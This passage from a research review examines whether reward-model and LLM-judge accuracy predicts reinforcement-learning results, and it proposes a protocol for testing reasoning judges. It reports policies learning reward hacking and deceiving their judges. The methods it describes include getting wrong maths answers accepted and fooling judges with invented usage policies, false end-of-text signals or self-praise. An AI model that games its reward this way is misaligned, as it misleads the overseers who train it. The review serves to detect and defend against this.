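| D | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |

The narrow model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the wide model reverses B and C. But the wide model's reward variance is 0.1125, 900 times the narrow model's 0.000125. In the simplified policies that Razin and colleagues analyse, where each answer has its own adjustable probability, true quality initially rises 24 times as fast with the wide model.

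As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount provably grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. It is also provable that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. These are extreme cases, chosen to show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast training.

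The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that mainly checks grammar would give varied scores to a weak policy's answers but nearly equal scores to a strong policy's. A benchmark score can't capture this difference because it is the same whichever policy the reward model trains.

Razin and colleagues say their GRPO experiments also support the theory. But in the example above, GRPO would remove the narrow model's handicap, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The narrow model's advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so it would teach the policy better than the wide model.

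Narrow scores could still cause problems with a reasoning judge because its score for the same answer varies from one analysis to the next. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.02. Only about a quarter of the variance in the narrow model's scores would then reflect differences between answers, and GRPO would magnify the noise along with those differences. For the wide model, more than 99% of the variance would reflect differences between answers. The useful measure for a reasoning judge used with GRPO is therefore the spread of its scores relative to this noise. This follows from the arithmetic of GRPO, but none of these studies has tested it as a predictor.

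### Some errors do no harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up involving four of the same researchers, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing. They used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Accuracy predicted the gain in gold score poorly, with rank correlations below 0.4 and some negative, even though the team measured accuracy on the training prompts.

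Ordinary accuracy predicts training results weakly, partly because some ranking mistakes hardly affect training. Suppose a reward model gives a policy's answers an average score of 5. If it gives 3 to a bad answer and 2 to a slightly better one, it has ranked the pair wrongly, but training generally makes both answers less likely. If it gives them 7 and 6, training may make the bad answer more likely. *Harm-aware accuracy* ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

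Other reward model mistakes can help training. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a much more common answer was worth 0.8, and all others were worth −1. A policy trained on these true values settled on the 0.8 answer for a long time. When the reward model wrongly gave that answer −1, the policy learned the best answer directly.

The main experiments used ArmoRM as the gold model. In Frick and colleagues' study, people rated the policy trained with ArmoRM only 11 points above its starting model, so a gain in ArmoRM score may not mean much to users. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another gold model and with GPT as the judge, which makes it less likely that ArmoRM alone explains the weak correlations.

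| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation between accuracy and the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on fixed answers | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Little difference from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

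The studies measured accuracy and results differently, so small gaps between these figures mean little. The general pattern is still plausible, because best-of-n and DPO on fixed answers use a reward model much as a benchmark does, while PPO and RLOO keep changing the answers it scores. The ten models built by Wen and colleagues also differed only in label noise, which accuracy measures well, but a developer usually has to choose among models with different origins and kinds of error.

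### Can the judge tell right answers from wrong ones?

In the school mathematics experiments, where judges answered only "Yes" or "No", Wang also measured how well each judge marked the policy's own solutions before training. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

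The outcome was how deeply the policy exploited the judge. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted at first and $f$ is the share it accepted in steps 101 to 150, the depth is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

A depth of 1 means that the policy learned to get every wrong solution accepted. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones tended to be exploited less. Over 12 pairings of policy and judge, the correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

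The capability gap, which compares the judge's skill at marking with the policy's skill at solving, had a correlation of only −0.30 with depth (interval −0.80 to 0.34), but twelve pairings are too few to rule out a role for the gap. Neither measure clearly predicted how quickly exploitation began.

Depth could also differ between judges with nearly the same AUC. When Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B supplied rewards for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, their AUCs were 0.697 and 0.702, but the depths were 0.80 and 0.98, respectively.

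Wang then looked for a better predictor than AUC among eight other measures. The best had a correlation of 0.95 with depth in the first eight pairings, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang fixed the prediction formula and tried it on three new judges, where its average error was 0.188, about twice AUC's 0.095. Three judges are too few to say which measure is better, but the test shows that a predictor chosen on a few cases can predict poorly on new ones. The fidelity score, which Lai and colleagues compared with policy results for only seven judges, still needs to be tested on new judges.

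### How much applies to reasoning judges?

As with other judges, a reasoning judge's accuracy is a limited guide to how well it will train a policy. In Liu and colleagues' study, two reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement with the gold judge, yet only one led to visible reward hacking. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the version of a judge with the best validation score did not train the best policy.

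It is less clear whether the positive results apply to reasoning judges that have been trained for the task. Wang limits the AUC result to judges without special training, and notes that other researchers found policies could still exploit more accurate maths verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. A trained reasoning judge can also accept a false premise, as gpt-oss-120b did with the invented usage policy, and testing a judge on ordinary wrong answers does not measure that weakness.

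Zhou and colleagues provide the closest thing to positive evidence. They found that accuracy on their maths benchmark predicted the results of DPO, but they too ran it on a fixed set of answers.

### Cost and evidence compared

Liu and colleagues' longest runs needed about 1.2 million analyses from the judge. The table compares that figure with the number of analyses each main measurement needs, assuming 500 prompts for the best-of-n tests and about 250 prompts with eight answers each for the tests on the policy's own answers. It excludes the cost of labels.

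| Measurement | Judge calls | Share of a long run | Evidence that it predicts training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | About 7,500 | 0.6% | Rules out weak scalar models, but does not rank good ones |
| Accuracy or AUC on the policy's own answers | About 2,000 | 0.2% | 12 pairings in maths, with direct judges |
| Score spread compared with noise | About 4,000 | 0.3% | Theory and experiments for spread, none for the comparison with noise |
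| Quality of best-of-16 choices | 8,000 | 0.7% | Direct evidence about selection only |
| Resistance to over-optimization, up to best-of-64 | 32,000 | 2.6% | Reveals exploitable errors that accuracy can miss |
| Two trial runs of 100 steps | About 205,000 | 17% | Tests training itself, but misses late exploits |

A judge resists over-optimization if the independent score keeps rising, or at least doesn't fall, as selection by the judge gets stronger. Wen and colleagues found that judges with similar accuracy differed greatly in this resistance. Wang also cites a paper on this approach by Kim and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025). The measurement takes little compute because one set of 64 scored answers per prompt also gives the result for every smaller n.

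In 11 of the 12 pairings in Wang's runs, the policy typically reached a depth of 0.5 within 100 steps, and in ten of those it took fewer than 50. A 100-step trial would therefore have exposed nearly all of these judges, but not the strategy in Liu and colleagues' study, where gold scores began to climb quickly only after step 700.

### Testing a reasoning judge before a long run

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, offer a model for such a test. Their protocol is for safety judges that return a probability and write no reasons. Developers fix the judge's question and confidence threshold, check its errors on labelled answers, train a policy while separate judges monitor it, and then have people label a sample. The team set only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the same case study, so these need testing elsewhere. The same order of checks would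 suit a reasoning judge:

1. Fix the judge's version, prompt and scoring method, and write down which results would rule it out. Criteria chosen after seeing the results are likely to fit those results too well.

2. Sample eight answers from the policy to each of about 250 training prompts, and have the judge analyse every answer twice. Use answer keys or human labels to measure accuracy for each type of request, and give the most weight to the worst one. Then compare how much scores vary between answers with how much they vary between two analyses of the same answer. If the two are about equal, the scores contain almost no information about the answers.

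3. Try to fool the judge. Add an invented usage policy, a false end-of-text signal, self-praise or extra requirements to ordinary answers, and reject the judge if these raise its scores. Next, let it choose the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, and have an independent judge score the choices. An independent score that falls as n grows is a warning of reward hacking.

4. Run at least two trials of 100 to 200 steps with the algorithm and type of reward planned for the full run. The type of reward can matter a great deal. When Lee and colleagues rewarded Llama policies with their judge's probabilities, the amount of harmful text that the judge confidently passed fell. When they rounded the same probabilities to 0 or 1, it rose in both runs. Train another policy with a direct judge built from the same model, to see whether reasoning is worth its cost.

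5. Score the trial policies with two reference judges from different model families. Neither should have supplied rewards, labels or analyses for the training judge, since a judge may share the blind spots of the model it learned from. Add a benchmark with checkable answers to see whether the policy is losing other skills.

6. Have people read at least 100 answers from the end of each trial, and some of the highest-scoring ones as well. If 3% of a policy's answers contain a trick, a random sample of 100 will include at least one 95% of the time. Other models are a poor substitute for these readers. In Lee and colleagues' audit, people found ten harmful answers that the safety judge had confidently passed, and no language model they tried caught more than one.

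7. During the long run, save snapshots and repeat the scoring and reading about every 100 steps. Treat a sudden rise in the reference scores as seriously as a fall, because a rise was the only sign in those scores that Liu and colleagues' Llama policy had learned to deceive its judges. If the judge, its prompt or the starting policy changes, repeat the tests from step 2.
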